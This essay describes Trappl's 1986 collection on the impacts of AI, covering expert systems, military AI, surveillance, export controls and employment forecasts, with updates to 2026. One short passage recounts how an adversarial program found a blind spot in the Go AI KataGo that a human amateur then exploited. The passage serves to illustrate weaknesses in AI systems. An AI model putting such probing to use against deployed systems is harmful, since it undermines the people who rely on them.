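# Impacts of Artificial Intelligence (1986), edited by Robert Trappl

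## What is the book, and how did it come about?

*Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1986), edited by Robert Trappl and published by the Dutch firm North-Holland, is a collection of essays on how artificial intelligence might affect science, technology, war, the economy, society, culture and politics. Its contributors were AI researchers from the United States, western Europe, Japan and two Soviet-bloc countries. Seven of the eight invited essays began as papers for a meeting on 15-17 August 1983 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Laxenburg, near Vienna, with member organisations from both East and West.

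Trappl, born in Vienna in 1939, was professor of medical cybernetics and artificial intelligence at the University of Vienna. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. *Robert Trappl*, the biography on the website of the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), lists a doctorate in psychology, a diploma in sociology and training in electrical engineering. He founded the institute in 1984, between the meeting and the book, and was still its director when OFAI (2024) celebrated his 85th birthday. He stayed interested in the concerns behind the 1986 collection, and his later books include one on computer methods for preventing wars and another on ethical systems for robots.

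Trappl wrote in the introduction that, after several years in the field, he had become "more and more troubled about the possible impacts of our research". A growing number of his colleagues worked for defence agencies. Others, in universities and companies, wondered whether their position was uncomfortably close to that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Researchers discussed these concerns at conferences, but Trappl thought the subject needed more systematic attention.

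### What AI meant in 1983

AI had no agreed definition. A survey at the field's main international conference in 1983 collected 143 definitions, most of which Trappl reduced to three: making computers smart, making computer models of human intelligence, and building machines that simulate intelligent behaviour. In practice, AI mostly meant programs that worked on symbols (words, facts, rules) that people had entered by hand. Three kinds of product were selling. Industrial robots repeated a movement that someone had programmed or guided them through. Natural language systems let people question a database in ordinary English; the best known, INTELLECT, ran in more than 300 installations. Most AI companies concentrated on the third kind, expert systems, which gave advice in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human experts. Trappl guessed that developers had already built more than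 a thousand of these.

His main example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. He reprints a simplified sample consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. MYCIN asks the doctor where the sample came from, what shape the organism is, how it reacted to the Gram stain (a standard laboratory dye test), and whether it grew with oxygen and whether it grew without it. After about a dozen answers, MYCIN recommends two antibiotics, with doses based on the patient's weight (1.7 milligrams per kilogram for the first). It also warns the doctor to reduce the dose of the first if the kidneys fail, and offers a second choice of treatment.

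Behind the questions lies a store of if-then rules. Trappl gives four toy versions, three of which are enough to show how the reasoning runs:

- If the stain is gram-positive, the organism is streptococcus.
- If the organism is streptococcus or bacteroid, penicillin is indicated.
- If a drug is indicated and nobody knows whether the patient is allergic to it, ask.

Suppose the laboratory reports a gram-positive stain. The program compares that fact with the "if" half of every rule, finds a match in the first, and adds "the organism is streptococcus" to its list of facts. It then compares the new fact with the rules, which lead it to penicillin and then to the question about allergy. This is forward chaining. The program can also use backward chaining, starting with a question such as when to prescribe penicillin and searching the "then" halves for rules that lead to that prescription. The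 inference engine carries out these steps and is separate from the knowledge base, which holds the rules. Another part explains to the user how the program reached its conclusion. Trappl thought the explanations especially important because they made users readier to accept the advice and exposed mistakes in the rules.

Trappl cites statistical studies of four medical systems, including MYCIN, in which evaluators accepted about 80% of the programs' diagnostic behaviour and agreed with one another about as often. This was impressive for the time, though MYCIN is not among the three medical programs he names as being in regular use. He also sees a weakness in the design. Such a program has a rule that leads from streptococcus to penicillin but no knowledge of what penicillin does to a bacterium. He doubts that this "surface knowledge" would let a program recognise the limits of its competence,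 where a careful doctor would stop giving advice.

Building an expert system was also slow and expensive. A "knowledge engineer" had to question the human expert and put the answers into a form the program could use. Better tools had reduced the labour from about 45 person-years to fewer than ten, but the special computers researchers preferred cost $60,000 to $100,000 each, and nearly all served one user at a time. Many in the field expected machine learning to remove the bottleneck. Trappl called it a core research area with most of the work still to be done.

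### The funding race

Governments had meanwhile decided that AI mattered. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-backed programme to build computers for AI, began in the early 1980s with, by Trappl's account, $45 million for its first three years. A group of American companies responded by founding a joint research corporation, MCC, whose main AI project was to receive $15 million a year for ten years. The US Department of Defense asked for $600 million for military research, mostly in AI, and private investors put more than $100 million into AI software companies. In Europe, Trappl lists $300 million for Britain's Alvey project, $50 million for a West German programme and $1.5 billion for ESPRIT, the European Community's programme in information technology. (The scanned text that IIASA offers online often turns the dollar sign into a 1 or an 8, so that Alvey seems to have cost 1,300 million.)

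These sums cover different things. AI was one of Alvey's four main research areas and the largest of ESPRIT's five, and the Pentagon's figure was a request. Hansard (1983) has a minister reporting an estimated cost for Alvey of about £350 million over five years, with industry paying half the cost of its own work, and Hansard (1985) puts the government's contribution at £200 million. At the 1983 exchange rate of roughly $1.50 to the pound, £200 million is $300 million, so Trappl's figure is probably the government's share alone. Japan started the race, yet its sum is the smallest government figure on his list.

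Much of this happened while the book was being prepared. In *Strategic Computing*, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The plan is dated 28 October 1983, ten weeks after the Laxenburg meeting. The European Community launched ESPRIT the following spring.

### The study

Trappl took his idea to the Austrian Federal Ministry for Science and Research. The minister, Heinz Fischer, who later became Austria's president, approved a grant to the Austrian Society for Cybernetic Studies, and IIASA agreed to co-organise and host the meeting. In the preface to *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Trappl and Vasko (1983) wrote that IIASA was interested because the effects of science and technology on society were a leading concern of its member organisations, and because the "long predicted upswing"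 of AI seemed at last to have begun. Tibor Vasko led the IIASA unit that ran the meeting.

The study aimed to identify and assess the effects of AI, so as to avoid damage and to encourage research that was socially helpful and economically useful. Trappl intended it for worried AI researchers, decision makers in government and business, and educated lay people. He looked for leading researchers who had already shown an interest in the subject, worked in different parts of AI, and came from countries with different social and economic systems. Each received the same questions. What would be the core research areas of the next ten years, and what results would they bring? What effects would AI have in that time on other sciences and technology, on society, and on the economy? What might the long-range results be? Which areas of AI would the author support, and why?

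These questions don't cover war or politics. Both are in the book's subtitle because Trappl gave them their own sections in his overview chapter, so the collection depends more on its editor for those two subjects than you would guess from the list of contributors.

Only AI researchers received invitations. Trappl admitted that this risked "overspecialization and omissions" but accepted the risk because he wanted detailed discussion among people who shared a background. The lack of economists and political scientists was a considerable drawback, since two of the questions concerned society and the economy. He planned to address this in a second stage, a conference that would take the book as its starting point and include sociologists, political scientists and decision makers.

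### Who came, and who wrote

Trappl invited twelve people. The table compares the invitation list with the attendance list in the book's appendix, the papers that Trappl and Vasko issued in August 1983, and the finished book.

| Invited | Country and field | At the meeting | 1983 papers | Book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Arbib | United States; computer science and brain theory | no | no | chapter 4 |
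| Margaret Boden | Britain; philosophy and psychology of AI | yes | yes | chapter 5 |
| Ronald Brachman | United States; industrial AI research | yes | no | no |
| Stefano Cerri | Italy; AI in education | yes | yes | chapter 6 |
| Ivan Havel | Czechoslovakia; theory and philosophy of AI | no | yes | chapter 7 |
| Friedhart Klix | East Germany; psychology of memory | yes | outline | no |
| Makoto Nagao | Japan; electrical engineering | no | yes | chapter 8 |
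| Nils Nilsson | United States; AI, president of the American AI association | yes | yes | chapter 9 |
| D.A. Pospelov | Soviet Union; AI | no | no | no |
| Peter Raulefs | West Germany; computer science | yes | no | no |
| Roger Schank | United States; language understanding (with Stephen Slade) | no | yes | chapter 10 |
| Tibor Vámos | Hungary; automation | yes | yes | chapter 11 |

Seven of the twelve came. A Soviet researcher, O. Kovrigin of the Institute of Systems Studies in Moscow, took part but wrote nothing for either volume. The book therefore has fewer contributors from the Soviet bloc than Trappl had planned. Two of the four researchers invited from there have chapters, and neither is from the Soviet Union.

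Half of the eight invited essays, which Trappl called position papers, are by people who did not attend the discussions. One of them was Havel, the brother of the dissident playwright Václav Havel and the only contributor whose entry in the appendix gives a street address and no institution. Trappl reports that the participants disputed his ideas about free will, which they must have done in his absence. Brachman, Klix and Raulefs joined the discussions but have no chapter. Their contributions can only have reached the book through Trappl's overview, which draws on the discussions but seldom records who said what.

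Of the four people without a chapter, only Klix appears in the 1983 volume, with a short outline from a psychologist's point of view. He expected that after 1985 research on human memory would revive the stalled work on language understanding. He also thought that people and computers together, a "hybrid-intelligence", would handle problems too complex for one human mind, such as weather forecasting. He had "no specific idea" about economic effects. The rest of his contribution is a circular about a planned research network on how people work with computers, with an invitation to a seminar in East Berlin. It reads like a note for colleagues, which is probably why it did not become a chapter, though Trappl gives no reason.

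Some of the texts are older than the date on the cover. Arbib's chapter is a public lecture from the University of Massachusetts on 15 April 1982, sixteen months before the meeting, so it does not follow the questionnaire. Nilsson's chapter has a copyright date of 1984. Boden's had appeared among the meeting papers, and she also published an article with the same title, *Impacts of artificial intelligence* (1984), in the journal *Futures*. The authors revised their texts for the book, sometimes by a single word. Boden, for example, changed her 1983 statement that progress in AI did not depend on the success of the Fifth Generation project to say that it did not depend "solely" on it.

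### What the book contains

A "one-hour course" in AI, for readers who know nothing about it, follows the introduction. Next is Trappl's overview chapter, which combines the position papers, the discussions and a literature search. He called it his own "naturally somewhat biased" view. The eight position papers fill fewer than ninety pages. The bibliography that follows is longer than all eight combined. It lists nearly 700 books, articles and research reports, and has a thesaurus and a keyword index to help readers search it. The book ends with two appendices. One gives the contributors' addresses, and the other describes the AI curriculum in Vienna, where one of the 28 course units was a seminar on the impacts of AI and the responsibility of scientists.

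The overview opens with the eight impacts that Trappl considered most important:

1. Less work, and different work, as machines take over physical and mental labour.
2. New industries, factories that make parts on demand, and a trade in "knowledge" where there had been a trade in "information".
3. A wider or a narrower gap between the rich North and the poor South.
4. Weapons systems that are more "efficient" but also more vulnerable.
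5. "Improved" surveillance by computer.
6. The spread of the "computational paradigm" through most of the biological and social sciences.
7. Computers and robots with "individuality".
8. Drastic changes in how human beings understand themselves.

Trappl put the quotation marks around "efficient" and "improved", and he meant them ironically. The sixth item refers to the habit of explaining natural processes as computations. In Boden's example, a biologist might ask what computation a substance in the body performs for the organism, as well as what its chemistry is. For the seventh, Trappl had in mind the AI researcher Richard Weyrauch's proposal for programs that nobody would ever switch off and that would build a model of the world and of their users from experience. He also cites the writer Neil Frude, who expected companion robots with personalities.

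The third of the eight forecasts names a subject but no direction of change, and none of them has a date. Trappl told his readers that the extent and direction of these effects would depend on several factors, some of which they could influence.

### Reception

North-Holland reprinted the book in 1987, so it found some readers. A search for reviews turned up library records but nothing that is clearly a review of this book. OFAI's biography of Trappl highlights ten of the 35 books he wrote or edited, and this one is not among them. Neither that biography nor IIASA's catalogue entry for the book mentions a second-stage conference, and it is unclear whether one ever took place. The book's influence on later writing about AI risk is also unclear. IIASA added the full text to its online archive in January 2016, and it is free to download.

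## What did the book say about war, surveillance and the duties of researchers?

Most of the book's discussion of war takes up about a page of the overview chapter. Trappl knew almost nothing about Soviet military research. He had read that Soviet scientists were trying to detect submarines automatically from the disturbance they leave on the sea's surface, and he doubted that this was their only project. He knew more about American research, which concentrated on speech recognition, vision and expert systems. One American project aimed to identify ships from sounds picked up by harbour microphones.

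The largest American plan was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. Trappl describes three systems from it:

- An autonomous land vehicle would drive itself, using computer vision and an expert system.
- A "pilot's associate" would help a fighter pilot manage the aircraft's flight and weapons in battle.
- A naval battle management system would forecast likely events, suggest courses of action, work out detailed plans, settle conflicts between competing goals and react as the battle changed.

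The naval system had the most ambitious job, because it would advise a commander on what the fleet should do next.

### Prediction and error

Trappl had two objections. One was that an expert system applies fixed rules, so anyone with a copy can run them too. Suppose a naval system has a rule that the fleet turns south when submarines approach from the north. An opponent who knows this can send a few submarines to the north and wait in the south. Trappl thought a commander using such a system would be easier to predict than a human decision maker, provided the opponent knew the rules and had faster computers. The opponent would need the speed to get the answer before the fleet acted on it. The opponent would also have to know, or control, what the system's sensors report, a condition Trappl leaves out.

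The other objection is that it is almost impossible to find every error in such a complicated program, and in battle there would be too little time to correct even an obviously wrong action. Trappl quotes the British computer scientist Charles Hoare, who used his 1980 Turing Award lecture to warn against Ada, a programming language developed for the US Department of Defense. Hoare appealed to American programmers and citizens to keep Ada "in its present state" out of nuclear power stations, cruise missiles, early warning systems and missile defence. Trappl noticed that the journal that printed the lecture carried a back-cover advertisement for "exceptionally fail-safe military applications software", in which the company promoted its use of Ada. He also mentions Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of about 400 computer scientists whose goals included challenging the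 dependence of both the American and the Soviet military on unreliable computer systems.

Hoare's warning about Ada has held up less well than Trappl's. Ada became a common choice for software that must not fail, including much of the flight software of the Boeing 777. But a good language prevents only some kinds of mistake, and a program that does exactly what its programmers wrote can still contain a bad rule about submarines.

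Most AI today is a network that developers train on examples instead of programming with written rules. What it learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules. The objection about prediction still applies to such systems, at least where an opponent can practise. In 2022 researchers set a program to play more than a million games against KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human champion. The program found that KataGo often failed to detect when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games early in 2023, with no computer helping during play. Such a weakness should be harder to find in war, because no navy would let its enemy fight a million practice battles against its system, but a stolen copy of the model would make the search much easier.

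The objection about mistakes is stronger now than it was in 1986. When a rule-based program gives bad advice, an engineer can trace the advice to a rule and change the rule. A trained network has no such rule, so its developers can train it further on the cases it got wrong, but then they have to check that its behaviour hasn't got worse elsewhere. Boden was already worried about rule-based programs that even computer scientists did not fully understand.

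### The strike on Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran has given an example of how such systems can fail. On the opening day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. At least 156 people died, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026), which reports the findings of a UN investigation, though other counts differ slightly. US forces were using Maven, an AI system that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets.

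It is fairly clear that the school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards but was separate from it. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a December 2025 satellite image that shows a wall between the two and people in front of the school. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), UN investigators concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the idea that it was hit by accident during an attack on the compound. They found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court, and the finding does not establish that American officers knew they were attacking a school full of children. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026)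 reports that the investigators described the American conduct as reckless.

Why the school was on the target list is less certain. The fullest explanation comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, saying that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Those findings don't support the headline, which blames AI alone. An earlier Bloomberg report explains how the intelligence went wrong. According to a summary for Russian state television, *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), an analyst had noticed changes at the site several years before the war and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official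 database that US forces use to choose targets, so the note never reached the commanders.

Maven's role is disputed. Bloomberg reported that it recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not the finding of an inquiry. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had not published the results by late October.

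If Bloomberg's account is right, Maven recommended the school because of an out-of-date database entry, so a program without bugs would have made the same recommendation. Trappl's point about time fits the case better. According to Erfan, the military relied on the system for work that used to take human analysts hours, and in those hours somebody might have looked at a recent picture. There is no public evidence that Iran predicted how the system would choose targets, so the war has not tested the objection about prediction.

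US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), now uses more AI to verify intelligence. This could help, because recent images showed the school. But the check must use information missing from the target database, or it will repeat the error in the database.

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, and by the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a treaty. The talks mainly concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. If Petraeus is right, a treaty on such weapons would not have covered Minab, because a person approved the target.

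### Three projects for two superpowers

Trappl also asked whether AI could reduce the tension between East and West, and he proposed three joint projects for American and Soviet researchers.

The first was a program to translate between Russian and English. Both countries were already developing such programs, but Trappl wanted a mixed team to write one that would run on both American and Soviet computers. He had in mind the "hot line" between Washington and Moscow, a telex link on which each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. With a shared program, the sender could see an authorised translation in advance and remove ambiguous phrases. But Trappl himself says, in his introduction to AI earlier in the book, that machines could not yet translate reliably and that people had to edit the results. He gives the example of a program that turned "out of sight, out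 of mind" into "invisible idiot". An unedited translation of that quality might have been worse than none in a nuclear crisis.

He also proposed a shared model of the world in the form of a semantic net, a map of concepts joined by labelled links. Suppose American researchers link "blockade" to "lawful pressure" and Soviet researchers link it to "act of war". The net would show this disagreement before a crisis made it dangerous, and might also show where the two sides agreed without knowing it. The translation program could use the same net to choose between meanings. Stuart Umpleby in the United States and Vadim Sadovsky of the Soviet Academy of Sciences were already leading a project to clarify the terms of systems science. Trappl called the project very ambitious but expected it to produce only verbal statements, whereas a semantic net would be precise enough for a computer to use.

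The last proposal was a joint study of past crises, including those that had not led to war, and an expert system based on it. The system would help to prevent a war or at least give both sides a common basis for discussion. "This may sound naive (and of course it is)", he wrote, but he asked how wise it was to build an expert system for an autonomous cruise missile, and whether the money for one missile would be better spent on these projects. His objection about prediction was that an opponent who knows your rules has an advantage in battle, but in a crisis both sides may be safer if each knows how the other is likely to respond.

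Twenty years later, in *Programming for Peace*, Trappl (2006) listed the three projects as proposals and mentioned no joint work that came of them. The Soviet Union had dissolved in the meantime, but he had kept working on the crisis project in another form. In the preface, he reasoned that defence agencies had funded AI from the beginning in order to wage war better, so a researcher who believes that AI works should also try using it to help people who want to prevent or end a war.

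By then he was using machine learning instead of rules taken from experts. OFAI's *Artificial Intelligence for the Avoidance of Crises and Wars* describes research that began in 1992 and came to rely on a database built under Jacob Bercovitch at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The updated version covers 333 conflicts between 1945 and 2000 and 5,066 attempts to manage them, such as mediations and negotiations. Each attempt has 218 variables. The team used the data in three ways:

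- Decision trees sort the attempts by a series of questions and show which answers go with success.
- Neural networks predict whether an attempt will succeed. They did significantly better than chance, but hardly better than simpler linear methods.
- A search program finds the five past cases most similar to a current crisis, so that an adviser can see what worked in them and how the present case differs.

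The search program is closest to what Trappl wanted in 1986. It leaves the judgement to the adviser. It was unfinished when the project ended, and OFAI says experts still had to test whether it was useful. Neither OFAI's description nor Trappl's introduction mentions any government using these tools in a crisis.

The decision tree for 1945-1989 differed significantly from the one for 1990-2000, which predicted outcomes better. Advice based on Cold War conflicts might therefore have misled a mediator in the 1990s, and patterns from the 1990s may not hold today. Also, if experienced mediators choose the easier conflicts, a tree will link experience with success even if experience makes no difference.

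In the 2006 book, Trappl wrote that by "peace" he didn't mean peace at any price, and that a war might even be needed to establish a lasting peace. His example was the American entry into the war against Hitler. He also pointed out that programs already existed to calculate a potential aggressor's losses. Such a forecast might deter an attack, but a low estimate could encourage an unjust one.

### Surveillance

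In the section on politics, Trappl turned from war to how a state could use AI against its own people. He wrote that AI "could make the powerful people even more powerful". Cameras were already recording people in streets, banks and subway stations. A computer with machine vision could analyse all these pictures and trace where individuals went and who was with them. Speech analysis could do the same for telephone calls, most easily in countries where the state owned the telephone company.

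Havel also feared that programs that understand speech could be used to listen in on private conversations. He classed this surveillance as an unintended effect of AI, because researchers would build the programs for some useful purpose and somebody else would use them to eavesdrop. Arbib wrote that a data bank could be an invaluable tool of oppression for a secret police force, while in a democracy home computers connected to data banks could help citizens become better informed.

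Trappl cites an older argument of Arbib's in reply to the fear of surveillance. Arbib argued that computers make it easier to find out what officials have stored than it was when they kept documents on obscure shelves. That is true, but computers also make searching easier for the police, and citizens benefit only if they have a right to see the documents.

Vámos wanted to give citizens that access. He thought science could not settle whether AI would strengthen democracy or "Big Brothers". Since others had written so much about the bad outcome, he described the good one. He argued that the state's administration dated from a time when clerks could read and the people could not. He expected that every citizen would soon be able to call up laws, regulations and government decisions on a television screen at home. Computers would decide routine cases by published criteria, ending favours and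 trickery. Cases that needed human judgement would go to a named person or body, so that everyone knew who was responsible. In Trappl's summary, citizens could also see the data stored about them and follow every case that concerned them, but only if they had asked the government for permission, which it could still refuse to the people with most reason to ask.

European law now addresses both sides of this argument. Since 2018, people in the European Union have had a legal right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, though the police can withhold some of it. The EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. The Act is less strict about searching recorded footage, which is closer to what Trappl described. It doesn't apply to systems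 used only for military or national security purposes.

### Export restrictions

Trappl expected AI to divide the Western countries from one another as well. He wrote that Japan and western Europe both feared that the United States would restrict exports of AI software or special AI computers, "perhaps under the pretense of defense considerations". Dependence on American suppliers was already expensive. One US company had a monopoly on the special computers, and the price of the same machine had risen by 20% in a year, while comparable machines had become much cheaper.

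The restrictions came much later and mainly targeted China. In October 2022 the US government limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, giving military uses as a reason. In January 2025 it issued a much broader rule that would have limited the chips most countries could buy and put controls on the most advanced models. Japan and seventeen other partners were exempt from the limits on chips, but Austria, Trappl's own country, was not. For a few months, part of western Europe faced roughly what Trappl had described, until a new administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

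### Who is responsible?

The overview chapter ends with five factors that would decide whether the effects of AI were good or bad, including export policy, technical progress and trade unions. Trappl thought technical progress was very hard to predict, and he recalls the incorrect forecasts that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made in 1958. Trade unions could protect employees from the drawbacks of AI or hold up its introduction.

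Trappl thought public opinion mattered because it influenced how AI funding was divided between military and civilian research. Many people in the European green movement opposed even microcomputers. He warned that the public might favour restrictive laws if it saw no benefit in AI, and added that the public might be right that there weren't enough benefits.

He put the responsibility of researchers first. He anticipated the objection that researchers have no better idea than politicians, business people or soldiers of what is good for humanity. He answered, "I personally see topics where I would refuse to cooperate", but didn't say which ones. He thought researchers should ask what effects their work might have, both before and during it, and then decide whether they can justify continuing.

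Havel doubted that this was the right way to put the problem. He argued that if people are asking whether to abandon a line of research, society must already be sick enough to have thought of the harmful use. The inventor of the microphone, in his view, is not fully responsible for hidden microphones, because people wanted to spy on one another long before, as they do in *Hamlet*. He thought the cure should begin with the social climate, and that the climate of his time could look after itself because AI researchers and the public were worried. This was a surprisingly hopeful view from Prague, where his brother had been released from prison only in February 1983.

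The microphone is a weaker example than it looks, because somebody has to listen to a hidden microphone, which limits how many people the police can spy on. A program that understands speech removes that limit. The wish to spy may be as old as Havel says, but a researcher who writes such a program enables a government to spy on more people.

Google worked on Maven early on, when the project's aim was to analyse video from drones. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter against the work and about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse the following year. This was the kind of refusal Trappl had asked of researchers, and it changed Google's policy. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, and was using Maven when the war on Iran began.

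## Whom did the authors expect to gain and to lose from AI?

The contributors wrote much more about jobs than about weapons, and they disagreed about how AI would affect employment. Makoto Nagao was the most confident. He reported that microelectronics had caused little unemployment in Japan, and he expected intelligent machines to create many more jobs than they destroyed, though he gave no figures. Small Japanese firms were short of skilled workers, and cheap robots could fill the gaps. He worried more about people who could not adapt to the new machines and would end up in low-level jobs that robots could not do.

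Tibor Vámos thought that a country's ability to deal with unemployment depended on its wealth. Poor countries could not provide workplaces or retraining, while rich ones could decide to move people into social care and other services, where he thought needs were "far from saturation". Because he believed that wealth came mainly from technology, he saw automation as part of the solution to unemployment.

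Roger Schank and Stephen Slade correctly expected AI to cause little unemployment for ten years. They reasoned that businesses would use AI programs mostly where human workers cost too much or the work was too dangerous, because the programs needed expensive computers and few people knew how to write them.

Margaret Boden expected heavy job losses in factories and offices, and new jobs in computing, care, education and leisure. Earlier machines had always led to enough new jobs in the end, but she thought workers displaced by AI might have fewer jobs to move into, because AI could in principle do any job that doesn't need personal human contact.

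### Nilsson's argument

Nils Nilsson went furthest. He assumed that AI would eventually do anything people can do, and do it cheaply. Even if AI creates new work, AI can then do the new work too. His argument has three steps:

1. People can consume only so much. Beyond some point they lack the time and attention for more goods and services, whatever the price. This limit may be far above today's consumption, but AI will make productivity grow faster and faster, and growth of that kind soon overtakes any fixed limit.
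2. Producers try to cut whichever cost offers the biggest saving. Nilsson calls this the "law of reduction". As long as wages are a large part of the cost of a product, producers have a reason to replace workers with machines, and they will continue until wages hardly matter.
3. Every dollar that somebody earns by working is a labour cost for some producer. If labour becomes a small part of all costs, wages become a small part of all income.

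Nilsson thought a typical farming family already earned less from its own labour than from its machines. Farm workers had been able to move to factories and offices, but he saw few similar alternatives for workers displaced by AI. Some people expected humans to keep doing nursing, teaching and marriage counselling, but he thought there were too few such jobs to support a whole economy.

When machines make food and furniture almost free, people have more money left for whatever is still expensive. Even a few human services could then take up much of their spending, so the number of jobs in these services may be the wrong thing to count.

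Nilsson also moves too quickly from a small labour share to unemployment. If the economy grows tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 10%, total wages still rise by two thirds. He answers that people who get most of their income from other sources will not want to work long hours, and he counts them as "unemployed" too, though their situation is very different from losing a job and having no income. The economist Robert Solow, who read the chapter before publication, doubted its premises but conceded that its conclusions could follow under certain other economic conditions.

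### Simon's reply

Another reader, Herbert Simon, sent Nilsson extensive criticisms. Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, had used the principle of comparative advantage in a 1977 book to argue that people and machines could all stay employed.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine is better at both, but it could write ten reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, whereas the person could write only one. It therefore makes sense to let the machine write and the person cook. Simon admitted that this doesn't determine the person's wage, which might even be too low to live on.

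To find out what happens to wages, he used a model in which the cost of making one unit of output equals its price:

wage × labour time + (1 + interest rate) × capital = 1

The labour time and capital are the amounts needed to make one unit. "Interest" covers everything the owners of capital earn. In the illustration below, each unit needs 0.4 of capital, and a new machine halves the labour time.

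| | Labour time | Interest rate | Paid for capital | Left for wages | Wage per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new machine | 2 hours | 5% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| After, with the same interest rate | 1 hour | 5% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| After, with a higher interest rate | 1 hour | 77.5% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

If interest stays at 5%, the wage doubles. Simon expected this because interest rates had been fairly steady in the past. Nilsson objected that the owners of the machine could take the whole gain, as in the last row. He argued that machines had become more productive and workers had not, and that society had chosen, through politics, to pay out the gain as wages and could choose differently. He wondered whether the high real interest rates of the early 1980s were a sign of such a change. They probably weren't, since real rates fell for most of the next 35 years.

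A return of 77.5% would also be hard to sustain. Investors would build more machines until the return fell, and the gain would pass to workers, because their number can't be increased in the same way. This supports Simon as long as every product needs some human labour. If machines can do the whole job, the extra machines also compete with workers, and his equation no longer determines the wage.

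### An economy that can automate everything

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models this case in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do all useful work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He agrees with Nilsson about the labour share and partly with Simon about wages.

He first explains why comparative advantage doesn't reserve any essential work for people. If only people grew food, its supply would stay fixed while computers produced more and more of everything else, and food would become so valuable that somebody would use computers to grow it. People could go on farming, but nobody would pay them more than it costs to replace them with computing power. Less essential work, such as live performance, may stay entirely human, but the same limit applies to its wages, because somebody would automate the work if it paid more.

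If all human work were worth 100 units of computing power and data centres held another 100, workers would receive half of all income. With 900 units in data centres they would receive a tenth, and with 9,900 a hundredth, even though their wages had not fallen. The figures Restrepo cites put the world a long way from this. He estimates the capacity of all computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of one brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But a program may need far less computation for a job than a brain does, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

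Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would work outside it only if they earned at least as much there. This holds for workers as a group, but some could still lose badly. It also requires that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce, the zone has to compete with data centres for it, though Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of both.

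His guarantee allows wages to rise for years and then drop back to where they started. In the main scenario of Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year.

Workers keep more under other assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical work is expensive to automate, and labour then keeps some share of income however much computing power grows. This result would not hold if good robots were cheap. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60% if new tasks balance the lost ones. Nilsson would have asked why machines couldn't do the new tasks. The dispute is therefore less about economics than about what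 AI will be able to do, and at what price.

So far the labour share has fallen, as Nilsson expected, but slowly. In American business outside farming it has gone from a little over 60% in the mid-1980s to roughly 55%. Most of the fall came before chatbots, and economists also blame foreign competition and the growing power of large firms.

### How the forecasts turned out

The most alarming estimate in the book comes from the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin. As Trappl reports it, rapid automation could eliminate 20 million American jobs by 2000, or 11% of the jobs that would exist without further new technology. The 20 million was the difference between two scenarios for 2000, not a predicted fall in employment. The percentage implies about 180 million jobs without the new technology and 160 million with it. In 2000 about 137 million Americans had jobs and fewer than six million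 were looking for one, so even the scenario with rapid automation had more jobs than there were people to fill them.

Forecasts of unemployment were too high. Nilsson quotes an economic consultant, Gail Garfield Schwartz, who thought that 20% or more of Americans might be out of work within a generation. The U.S. rate in 2000 was 4%. Leontief's simulations for Austria projected that unemployment would rise from 2% to 10% by 1990 unless people worked shorter weeks. Austrian unemployment reached about 5% by the national count, though many industries did shorten the week from 40 hours to 38.5.

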